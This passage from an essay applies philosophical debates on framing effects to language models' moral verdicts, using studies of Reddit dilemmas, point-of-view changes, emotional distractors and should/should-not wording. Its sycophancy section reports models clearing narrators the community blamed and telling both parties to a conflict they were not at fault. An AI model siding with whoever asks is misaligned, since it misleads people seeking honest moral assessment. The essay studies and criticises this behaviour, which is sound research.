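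The 70 percent is an average. Of 100 people who read frame A, 90 say "right", and 70 of those 90 would have said "wrong" under frame B, so the chance that the other frame would have changed their answer is about 78 percent. For people who read frame B and say "wrong", it is 70 in 80, or 87.5 percent. For people who answer against their frame's influence, it is zero. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are in or which way it pushes them, but someone testing a model can find out. If "kept it" makes a verdict of "wrong" more likely, and the woman writes "kept it" but the model's verdict is still that she did nothing wrong, the wording probably doesn't explain that verdict.

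The method also assumes that nobody changes their answer in the opposite direction. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, correctly object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a particular person would have switched. The same 90 and 20 percent would appear if, in every 100 people, 80 changed from "right" to "wrong" and 10 changed from "wrong" to "right", so that 90 percent switched. The 70-point difference between the groups is only the minimum share of people who would switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore showed both frames to the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and testers of models can do this too.

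### Is 80 percent good enough?

Demaree-Cotton applied her method to the published studies she knew of that asked specifically for moral judgments and reported usable percentages. In one, by Haidt and Baron, a man sells a used car and lies to the buyer about a likely defect. Some participants read versions in which the two are strangers, then acquaintances, then friends. Others read the versions in reverse order. Of those who began with strangers, 88 percent rated the lie as worse between friends, compared with 66 percent of those who began with friends. By her method, order determined 22 percent of these judgments and left 78 percent unchanged.

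Her survey contains 30 statistically significant effects. The share of judgments left unchanged ranged from 60 to 96 percent, with a mean of 79.8 and a median of 80. She left out comparisons that showed no significant effect, and including them would have raised the average. Three of the four lowest figures came from one study with only 25 people in each group.

Sinnott-Armstrong declined to name a cutoff, but he gave a 45 percent probability of error as an example of one too high for a justified belief. Demaree-Cotton compares this with her own figure of about 20 percent and concludes that he has not shown moral intuitions to be unreliable. She thinks 80 percent reliability is probably enough for an initial justification that further evidence could still remove, though she admits her intuitions about this are not very strong.

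However, her comparison mixes two quantities. The 0.45 is the probability that a judgment is wrong, while the 20 percent is the probability that the frame determined the judgment. If two frames are equally common and 20 percent of judgments flip between them, the flips guarantee an error rate of only 10 percent. A guaranteed error rate of 45 percent would require 90 percent of judgments to flip. Framing alone is therefore even further from Sinnott-Armstrong's example than she suggests. But the 80 percent of judgments that stayed the same might also include many errors. Andow notices that Demaree-Cotton, who is careful about this elsewhere, treats 80 percent consistency as 80 percent reliability in her conclusion.

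How much error is tolerable may also depend on what is at stake. McDonald and colleagues argue that the same degree of unreliability could be acceptable where mistakes do little harm but unacceptable where they could break up a family. Demaree-Cotton grants that important beliefs might need a higher standard, but thinks Sinnott-Armstrong has to argue for one. If they do need one, a model's verdict about ten pounds might be justified while its verdict about whether to stop treating a dying parent is not, even if rewording changes both equally often.

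### Several frames at once

Laboratory studies usually vary one frame at a time, whereas a real message combines several, such as its order, tone, narrator and choice of verbs. If each of three frames had an independent 20 percent chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and replies that she knows of no research on how such frames interact. Their effects might add up, but they might also oppose each other or all fall on the same few judgments.

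A better reply is that this 49 percent is not a probability of error either, because a model's reliability depends on what share of wordings would reverse its verdict. With enough possible wordings, perhaps almost any verdict would change under one of them. But suppose a model gives the right verdict in 999 wordings out of 1,000. The remaining wording would have reversed any of those verdicts, yet the model is wrong only once in 1,000.

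Demaree-Cotton points out that a figure of 20 percent could mean that everyone is vulnerable to wording a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. She suspects the truth lies in between. Likewise, an average over several models could include one whose judgments shift constantly, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

### When only the strength changes

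Andow concedes for the sake of argument that people's yes-or-no answers are fairly stable, but argues that framing is still a problem because it changes how strong their intuitions are. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 6, and the average is 1.2 in one frame and 2.5 in another. They tend to disagree in both frames, so few answers change from disagreement to agreement, but they disagree much less firmly in the second.

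The strength of an intuition matters when intuitions conflict. Andow imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits one is not entitled to and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the false claims and only mildly about the help, and Jane feels the reverse. They would give the same yes-or-no answers but would probably design different benefits systems. A frame that altered the strength of their intuitions could therefore change their conclusions without changing either answer.

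In a model, strength might correspond to the probability it assigns to "wrong", or to the confidence it expresses. If a new wording lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.6, software that always picks the most likely word would still print "wrong". The change could matter if the woman then asked whether to return the ten pounds or spend it on her son's school trip, because the model would have to weigh the wrong of keeping the money against the value of the trip.

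Andow suggests that philosophers ignore the strength of their intuitions and use only their direction, but he worries that much of the weighing happens automatically. The same worry applies to models, because asking for only a verdict keeps strength out of the answer but doesn't stop it from affecting any weighing that produced the answer.

### May's defense and Demaree-Cotton's second thoughts

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) defends moral knowledge against *debunking arguments*, which try to show that moral beliefs are unjustified because of what causes them. He argues that these arguments face a dilemma, because either the irrelevant factor has no substantial influence on moral beliefs, or it does, but not in a way that makes them unjustified. He argues that framing has no substantial influence, since it affects only a minority of judgments, and those only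 slightly.

McDonald, Yin and colleagues, again including Sinnott-Armstrong, criticized May's estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and argued that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were correct. May replied in *Defending optimistic rationalism* that his optimism was cautious and only of the "glass half full" sort. Part of this disagreement is about how much error is compatible with justification, and more data would not settle that part. May's estimates are about people, so they don't show whether wording has a small influence on a particular model.

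In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton thinks May concedes too much, and she also rejects the test behind her own survey. She now argues that a judgment may be justified even if it would have been different in another frame, because its justification depends on the process that actually produced it. She imagines that an experimenter makes her angry about something unrelated and then gives her a moral case. The anger makes the case seem important, so she thinks carefully about the victim and concludes that the character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made her cheerful instead, she would have daydreamed about the weekend and absent-mindedly decided that the act was fine. Her careful judgment seems justified, even though a different mood would have changed it.

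Something like this could happen in a model. "I kept it" might lead it to work out whose money it was, while "I did not go back" might lead it to write a quick reassurance. The verdict it worked out could then be justified even though the other was not. One of the two verdicts would still be false, so the guaranteed error across both wordings would be unchanged, but the errors might all be in the quick replies.

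This seems correct, and it means that we can't tell from a flip rate which of a model's verdicts are unjustified. But this point helps the model's case only if the wording affects how carefully the model works. If both messages lead to equally careful analyses with opposite conclusions, we have no reason to trust one more than the other.

### Cases that no wording would change

In reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insisted that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that the deliberate torture, humiliation and rape of a child is wrong. His claim is very hard to doubt. Many framing studies use strange dilemmas about which people have no settled opinion, so we may learn little from them about cases like his. Hebert (2013) argues in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism* that the three studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites are not evidence that all moral intuitions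 are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton compares that inference to concluding that eyesight in general is unreliable because people misjudge very distant objects.

Some trolley cases seem to resist framing too. In one, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Lanteri and colleagues found that 46 percent of people called this acceptable when they read it after the lever case and 48 percent when they read it first. People were almost evenly divided about the footbridge, so a judgment need not be obvious to be steady. (These are group figures, and some individuals might still have switched.)

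Sinnott-Armstrong's answer, quoted in *Framing Effects*, is that we should apply the general probability of error to each moral intuition until we have "some special reason" to put it in a safer class. Such a reason is easy to find for the belief that torturing a child is wrong. But he can then say that this belief depends on an inference after all, the inference that it belongs to a safer class. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* disputes the resulting dilemma, that our moral beliefs are unjustified if we have no reason to think they are reliable, and inferentially justified if we do.

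Demaree-Cotton replies convincingly that removing a reason for doubt is different from providing a reason for belief. Someone who learns that framing effects are weak might infer that her belief that torture is wrong is *justified*. But she could not infer that torture is *wrong*, and the weakness of framing effects isn't why she believes it is. Similarly, an eye test might remove a doubt about whether a witness could see the thief, but it is no evidence of who the thief was.

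The same reply could defend some of a model's verdicts. If a model judged the torture of a child to be wrong in ten thousand different wordings, its inconsistency about trolley problems would be a poor reason to doubt that verdict. But most people who ask a model for moral advice already know that torturing children is wrong. They ask about cases like the ten pounds, and a model that is stable on the clear cases may not be stable on those.

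### Cases with no determinate answer

The calculation of guaranteed error assumes that every case has a true answer, but some may not. Keeping an extra penny is presumably not wrong, and keeping an extra thousand pounds presumably is, but there may be no exact sum at which keeping the money becomes wrong, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. In a borderline case, perhaps neither "that was wrong" nor "that was not wrong" is true or false. A model that gave both verdicts would then have said nothing false.

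If 5 of the 20 flips in the earlier example were in borderline cases, the flips would guarantee only 15 false verdicts out of 200, or 7.5 percent. But this wouldn't make the model more reliable, because reliability is the share of true beliefs, and the verdicts in a borderline case would be neither true nor false. A borderline flip would therefore contain no true verdicts, one fewer than an ordinary flip. To defend the model's reliability, one would have to leave borderline cases out of the count or argue that both verdicts are acceptable.

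Two different answers can both be acceptable when the question is what to do. If returning the money in person and returning it by post are equally good, a model that recommends one on Monday and the other on Tuesday has made no mistake. The two recommendations are compatible, so they should not count as a flip.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has made the more radical suggestion that in some cases "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance", so there is no underlying view for the frame to distort. *Framing Effects* finds too little evidence to say whether he is right about moral judgment, but adds that if he is, this would support Sinnott-Armstrong. A language model that fit Kahneman's description would react to particular descriptions of an act without having any belief about the act itself.

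If a case counted as borderline whenever a model flipped on it, no amount of flipping could count against a model. Disagreement among people does not show that a case is borderline either, since people can disagree about questions that have answers. If a case really is borderline, the model should say so. A model that confidently answers "wrong" one day and "fine" the next is overconfident both times, even if neither answer is false.

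### What could restore the justification

If Sinnott-Armstrong's argument succeeds, it shows only that moral judgments lack noninferential justification in the affected circumstances. It does not show that they are false or that they can never be justified. McDonald and colleagues say that inference could still justify them.

Nonmoral judgments can shift too. According to *Framing Effects*, people judge an object's distance differently depending on whether someone else in the scene could interact with it. They can still find out the exact distance by using a tape measure. No instrument measures right and wrong, so confirming a moral judgment would require an argument.

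In the case of the ten pounds, a model could easily argue that money paid by mistake still belongs to the payer, that people should return what belongs to others when this takes little effort, and that going back to the shop would take the woman little effort. After her other message, it could just as easily argue that the mistake was the shop's and that nobody has to make a special trip to correct it. An argument that changes along with the verdict does not independently confirm it. To do that, the argument would need premises that the model accepts, for good reason, however the woman tells the story.

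The woman could instead ask her question in twenty different wordings and accept the most common verdict. If nineteen of the answers agreed, she would have good evidence that the verdict did not depend on a particular phrase. That would remove one reason to doubt the verdict, but it would not give her a reason to think that keeping the money was wrong, because the model could be making the same mistake in all nineteen answers.

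## Which rewordings should make no difference, and how far verdicts move under them

A flip is evidence of error only if the two versions of a case are alike in every morally relevant respect. If the woman's second message had added that the cashier told her to keep the extra ten pounds, the model would have been right to change its verdict. So before counting flips as errors, we need to know which changes a good judge would ignore.

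### Five kinds of change

*Surface edits* change details that have no bearing on the case. The woman might mention that it was raining, or leave out what she had gone to buy. A good judge's verdict should stay the same no matter how many of these edits are made.

A change of *point of view* keeps the events but changes who tells them, as when "I kept the money" becomes "she kept the money". This also looks irrelevant to the verdict, though this is disputed.

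*Persuasion cues* are remarks that push toward a verdict. The woman might write that she doesn't think she did anything wrong, that all her friends think she did, or that this isn't the first time. These remarks don't change what happened at the shop, but some are evidence about it. Someone who often keeps extra change is less likely to have forgotten to take it back, and her friends may know things she left out. A judge can reasonably give such remarks some weight, but would be wrong to just adopt the friends' opinion.

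A change of *protocol* keeps the story the same but changes how someone asks for the verdict. The model might have to choose from fixed labels or answer freely, and it might give its verdict before or after its explanation. None of these changes adds information about the ten pounds, although explaining first might lead to a better verdict, as thinking before answering often does in people.

Finally, the *morally relevant facts* can change. The cashier may have said "keep it", or the shop may take missing money out of her wages. A good judge has to respond to such facts, but not always with a new verdict. A judge who already thought keeping the money was wrong would think so more firmly after learning about the wages.

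### "You" and "Jim"

Philosophers have argued about the role of point of view in human moral judgments. In a case devised by Bernard Williams, Jim is told that a crowd of innocent villagers will go free if he kills one of them himself, and that all of them will be killed if he refuses. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, in *Moral intuitions*, gave this case to 40 undergraduates and 62 professional philosophers, half of whom read about "Jim" and half about "you". Among the undergraduates, 53 percent thought Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19 percent thought "you" were. The philosophers were more likely to think "you" were obliged than Jim was.

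*The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008) had already used differences of this kind to support Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against moral intuitions. This assumes that it makes no moral difference whether the captive is Jim or the reader. One could object, as Williams thought, that what a person should do depends partly on his own deepest commitments, and a pacifist reader may have commitments that Jim lacks. But the case doesn't describe Jim's commitments, so the reader has no reason to think that Jim's duty to shoot is stronger than hers would be.

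The effect may not be real. Each percentage for the undergraduates comes from only about 20 people. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study with high statistical power that found no significant effect of perspective in laypeople or moral philosophers.

Someone who asks a model for advice also differs from Jim in being the only witness. When a woman who kept ten pounds writes that she didn't notice until she got home, a careful judge might wonder whether that is true. The same claim from a neutral narrator would deserve more trust. So a judge could have good reason to blame a person somewhat more often when she tells the story herself.

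### Nearly three thousand Reddit disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the most detailed test of these differences in models. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute they were involved in and strangers vote on who was to blame. The forum has five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

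Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven versions of each post: three with surface edits, two with a changed point of view and six with persuasion cues. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

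Because sampling is random, a model can also give different verdicts on the same text. The share of cases in which this happens is its *noise floor*, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured as the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
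| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond random variation, since the 7.5 percent flip rate lies within the noise floor of 4 to 13 percent. This comparison is a little generous to the models. The noise floor counts a post whenever any of three runs differs from the others, whereas a flip involves only one new verdict. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so two single runs would disagree on about two thirds as many posts, or roughly 5.5 percent on average and 2.6 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3 percent of surface edits, so trivial details do seem to affect it.

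Changing the point of view moves verdicts far more than surface edits do. One version retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and 27.3 percent of verdicts flipped. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and 21.3 percent flipped. For 37.9 percent of all the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped under a change of point of view.

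The persuasion cues had effects that were smaller and easier to understand. Adding that other people blamed the narrator moved verdicts toward blame by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift of any cue. This might be a reasonable response to evidence or mere deference to a crowd, and the experiment can't show which. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points, which is hard to explain if the models were simply sycophantic.

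### The Earl Grey case

In one post, a man describes his girlfriend of three years, who often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. While he was making himself tea, she asked for an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her into changing her mind. She was upset because she felt judged and thought she couldn't talk to him if she became anxious later. He ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision.

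Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the other blamed the girlfriend. When the rewriting model replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three blamed him instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 said he should have respected her autonomy.

His confidence can't have made the nudge wrong, because he expressed it only afterwards, though it may be unattractive and might be weak evidence that he pushed harder than he admits. If the nudge was paternalistic, it was just as paternalistic in the original post. In their explanations, the models cite her autonomy, which was at stake in both versions, and not the sentence that changed. Across all the edits of this post, the models changed their verdict 26 times, and 24 of those changes were from finding the man innocent to blaming him.

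### Where the flips occur

Verdicts changed most often when a model had originally found no one at fault, as in the tea case. In 54.0 percent of these cases, the verdict on the rewritten post was different. (A passage about the tea case gives 30.2 percent, with no explanation of how the two figures are related.) The rate was 50.6 percent when the original verdict was "everyone at fault", 29.8 percent for "narrator at fault", and 8.9 percent for "other party at fault".

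Models' verdicts also flipped more often on posts where they were less consistent to begin with. In an analysis that used separate runs to measure uncertainty and to count flips, the correlation ranged from a weak 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower ones are more trustworthy because they come from separate runs. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96 percent of posts, yet its verdict flipped on 17 percent of the changes in point of view. If the woman sent it the same message five times and got the same answer each time, she would still know little about how it would answer if her sister told the story.

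If some of these posts are borderline cases, the models should express more doubt about them, but they did not in the retold versions. When explaining their verdicts, the models used slightly more confident wording for third-person stories than for the originals, though the difference was less than one word in a thousand.

### What the point-of-view figure implies

If a change of point of view is morally irrelevant and every post has a true answer, a flip rate of 24.3 percent means at least 12 percent of all verdicts on the original and retold versions are false.

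Only 55 percent of these flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest moved between verdicts such as "no one at fault" and "other party at fault", a difference that matters less to someone asking about her own conduct. If we count only the first kind, the flip rate is about 13.4 percent and the guaranteed error about 6.7 percent.

Both minimums are less certain than they look, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the question and the labels along with the point of view. The models chose from labels such as "You're the Asshole" for the original posts and "At Fault" for the retold versions. A person can be at fault without being an asshole. If the woman failed to return the ten pounds only out of laziness, a model could judge her at fault but not an asshole without contradicting itself. Repeating the experiment with the same labels throughout would show how much of the 24.3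 percent comes from point of view.

The results don't support the charitable explanation that the models were sensibly allowing for a narrator's bias. If they were, they should have blamed the narrator less often when a neutral voice told the story, but 1,852 of the point-of-view flips changed the verdict on the narrator from innocent to blamed, and 1,254 did the reverse. These figures are only suggestive because they combine the third-person version with the plainer first-person one.

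### Changing how the question is asked

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their protocol tests on a balanced sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. On the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. This move changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

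Over the whole sample, verdicts under different fixed-label protocols agreed 67.6 percent of the time. An appendix gives higher averages for the individual models, from 71 to 78 percent. Since the position of the instructions has nothing to do with who was to blame, this rate of disagreement would mean that at least about 16 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

The order of verdict and explanation is a more complicated case, because a model that explains first may consider both sides before giving a verdict. Models that explained first did spread the blame more widely. Some of their verdicts could be justified even if those given before an explanation were not, as with Demaree-Cotton's careful and absent-minded judgments. But one would have to show that the verdicts given after an explanation were better, since a difference alone would not establish this.

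Most people who ask for advice don't supply a list of labels. When the models received only the post, with no instructions, 55 percent of their verdicts on the original posts differed from the ones they gave with fixed labels. That figure is rough, because another model sorted the free answers into the five verdicts and matched human raters only about half the time. The sorting model was much better at telling whether an answer blamed the narrator, and on that question the verdicts mostly shifted away from blame. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent, and about a fifth of the answers gave no verdict. Someone who tells a model her story may therefore get a much gentler answer than tests with fixed labels suggest.

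Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three fixed-label protocols on 67.8 percent of posts without extended reasoning and 69.2 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so on 61.3 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4 percent against 58.9 percent, but the two models differ in much besides reasoning.

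The reasoning models often rechecked their conclusions, but mainly on the hard posts. Their verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time on posts they rechecked under every protocol, and 76.2 percent of the time on posts they never rechecked. Rechecking was probably a sign that a post was hard rather than a cause of the instability, but it didn't remove the instability.

### Newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios with their reasoning modes on and off. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned first.

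This result is encouraging, but ten pairs are weak evidence. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of such pairs would still have about a 24 percent chance of being consistent on at least nine of the ten. The older models also kept about 92 percent of their verdicts under surface edits, so 90 to 100 percent consistency on paraphrases is not clearly an improvement. Madur did not test changes of point of view, which had caused most of the instability.

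Switching on reasoning changed 1 percent of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Ten other scenarios each came in three versions that varied characteristics such as a person's race, nationality or criminal history. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied across versions in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with it. Reasoning reduced the number from two to one for two other models and increased it for none. Race should almost never affect whether an act was wrong, but criminal history sometimes might, so this small test mixes changes a judge should ignore with some that might matter.

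### Picnics and bad smells

Moods affect people's moral judgments, and emotional wording has a similar effect on models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative feelings to moral situations without changing the act. Positive feelings made seven models more approving, negative ones made them less approving, and the additions reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models were less susceptible. However, feelings within a situation can be morally relevant. If the cashier laughed when she learned of her mistake, her laughter would suggest that the loss did her little harm.

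Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tried to avoid this problem by putting the emotion in a separate short story, which the model read before the moral question. The stories were about things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. They admit they still can't guarantee that the stories are irrelevant for every purpose.

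One test used clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Putting an unpleasant story before the question lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, would choose the decent action by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest drop in any model was only about 9 points, so most of the effect on Llama came from having any story before the question. The emotion clearly mattered in another test, where Gemma-3-4B judged other people's everyday conduct. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that it would answer "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

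Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect on their verdicts, and with some models the effect grew. This may be because the models were not always making moral judgments. After a description of a messy roommate, one reasoning model's notes included speculation about whether the user was in a bad mood and how that would influence the decision. The model seems to have been predicting what an annoyed person would do rather than judging what anyone ought to do.

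Shaw and colleagues measured changes in probability, which can occur without reversing the verdict. Three of the four models in their main-text experiments were small, and the effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large one.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

The cashier might describe the same events and ask whether she was wrong to be angry with a customer who kept the ten pounds. A model that sides with whoever is asking is *sycophantic*. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called ELEPHANT to measure this. In one test, eight models judged posts from the same Reddit forum, all of them posts where the community had blamed the narrator. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 42 percent of them. One narrator had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o praised the narrator's intention to clean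 up.

A model that disagrees with Reddit users isn't necessarily wrong, so a later version of the study by Cheng and colleagues added a test that relies less on their verdicts. It paired each story with a version told by the other party. On average, the eleven models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of conflicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test with 1,000 pairs of stories and newer models. They tested each model through its chat website and through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. Gemini 3 Flash sided with both parties in 11 percent of conflicts through the API and 21 percent on the website. The rates were 22 and 38 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 20 and 45 percent for ChatGPT-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sided with both parties less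 often on the website (43 percent) than through the API (82 percent).

Clearing both parties can be consistent, although Klem and Peters think it requires inconsistent judgments. In one of their examples, a 15-year-old is annoyed that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. One can reasonably think that neither of them did anything terrible. But the models had to answer either "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". They had no label for a dispute in which nobody was at fault, so they could express that view only by clearing both. The rates therefore probably overstate the inconsistency. The missing label can't explain the difference between website and API, however, because the stories were the same. DeepSeek's pattern of verdicts must have changed in at least 39 percent of the conflicts.

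Reasoning may reduce this sycophancy, since Wang reports less of it in DeepSeek R1 in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*. Klem and Peters collected their data in April and May 2026, and models have changed since then. *FIGS* (2026) examined a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, but for a different purpose. It criticized ELEPHANT's other scores for counting a warm reply as more sycophantic than a cold one regardless of the verdict, even though a model can be kind to the woman and still tell her to return the money.

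### When the facts change

Verdicts can move too little as well as too easily. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on dilemmas in which the only way to prevent some harm is to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. It varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good consequences, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act.

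Only the change from strangers to family adds a new fact. The dilemma already stated that killing the leader would save the hostages, so spelling out that benefit or describing the hostages' screams mostly makes a known fact more vivid. If a verdict shifts in response, that could be a framing effect rather than proper responsiveness. Philosophers also dispute whether family ties can justify killing someone, so a model that refused to treat its user's family differently might be either insensitive or impartial.

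The experiment also lacked a control with irrelevant changes, as the paper acknowledges. Shaw and colleagues provide something close to one, using hard dilemmas from the same original collection. Their irrelevant stories about picnics and bad smells moved the models' probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average. Those averages ignore direction, so random variation inflates them, and they come from different and mostly smaller models. Still, if an irrelevant story can move a model about as far as making the hostage a relative does, a shift after the hostage becomes a relative is poor evidence that the model recognized the importance of that change.

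A survey of 132 people gives a partial comparison. People shifted most when the victims were family, by 12 points, and least when the wording spelled out the consequences, by 8, whereas most models were most sensitive to consequences. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. One small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched people's answers on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas, but after consequences or emotion were added, its shifts were closer to people's than those of several models that had matched more of the original answers. Asking each question only once could easily miss this difference.

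A model can make mistakes by changing its verdicts too rarely as well as too often. Suppose two models, X and Y, each judge 100 pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, and 100 pairs in which one added fact, such as the cashier saying "keep it", makes a wrong act permissible. X changes its verdict in 5 of the irrelevant pairs and 10 of the relevant ones, while Y changes its verdict in 15 and 90. At least one verdict in a pair must be wrong if the model changes its verdict over an irrelevant difference or keeps it despite a relevant one. X has made at least 5 + 90 = 95 mistakes in 400 verdicts, and Y at least 15 + 10 = 25, yet a test of stability alone would favor X.

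This calculation assumes that the cashier's permission would make it all right to keep the money, a moral claim that people who disagree about the original case could easily accept. A reliable judge must ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do. Evidentialism requires the same, since a verdict that stays the same when the evidence reverses can't fit the evidence both times. X may be right that the woman should have returned the ten pounds. But if X would have condemned her just as firmly after the cashier told her to keep the money, its verdict probably doesn't depend on whose money it was.

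## Whether rewording changes the judgment or only the answer

A model's answer might change while its judgment stays the same, just as a voter who misreads a ballot can mark the wrong box without changing her mind. This is especially likely if the model has to answer in one word. Suppose someone tells a model about the ten pounds and asks, "Do you approve of what she did? Answer yes or no." If the model answers "no", it may disapprove of what the woman did. But it may also tend to produce "no" regardless of meaning, because the word is common, or tend to pick whichever option comes last in the instruction.

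Asking "Do you oppose what she did?" would help to separate these explanations. A model that disapproves should now answer "yes". If it answers "no" again, its answers conflict, and a simple count would record a flip. But the model might have had the same view of the woman throughout, or no view at all, and just tended to answer "no".

Many models lean toward answering "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. People who answer surveys, by contrast, tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also found that models judged more negatively with two options than with a continuous scale.

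A forced choice can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two options to each dilemma, including a compromise. All 12 models tested chose the added options more often when the prompt mentioned practicality and resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The wording of the prompt can therefore still affect a model's answer when it has more than two options.

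### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted agreeing with the first statement, or disagreeing with the second, as endorsing the robbery.

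By this measure, four small models that anyone can download endorsed the proposed acts 24 percent of the time when the statement said "should" and 77 percent when it said "should not". Commercial models changed less on average, with the rate rising from 25 to 34 percent for American models and falling from 37 to 21 percent for Chinese ones.

The small models mostly disagreed with whichever statement they read. They agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time, so the jump to 77 percent doesn't mean that the word "not" turned them in favor of robbery. If we pair an answer to one statement with an answer to the other, the model must have rejected both in at least 53 percent of pairs.

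Rejecting both "should" and "should not" can be coherent, because they are *contraries*, which can't both be true but can both be false. If the woman could just as well return the ten pounds by post, it is false both that she should go back to the shop in person and that she should not. The negation of "she should go" is "it is not the case that she should go", which leaves her free not to go. Someone who disagrees with "he should not rob the store" has therefore said only that robbing it is not forbidden.

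Elkins and Chun recognize this and treat their measure as an upper limit on endorsement. They don't think this explains the swing, because two people who read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations, found only one that called the act permissible but not required. That is fairly good evidence, but another 23 responses were uncertain or refused to take a side, and someone who is unsure might also decline to agree with either statement.

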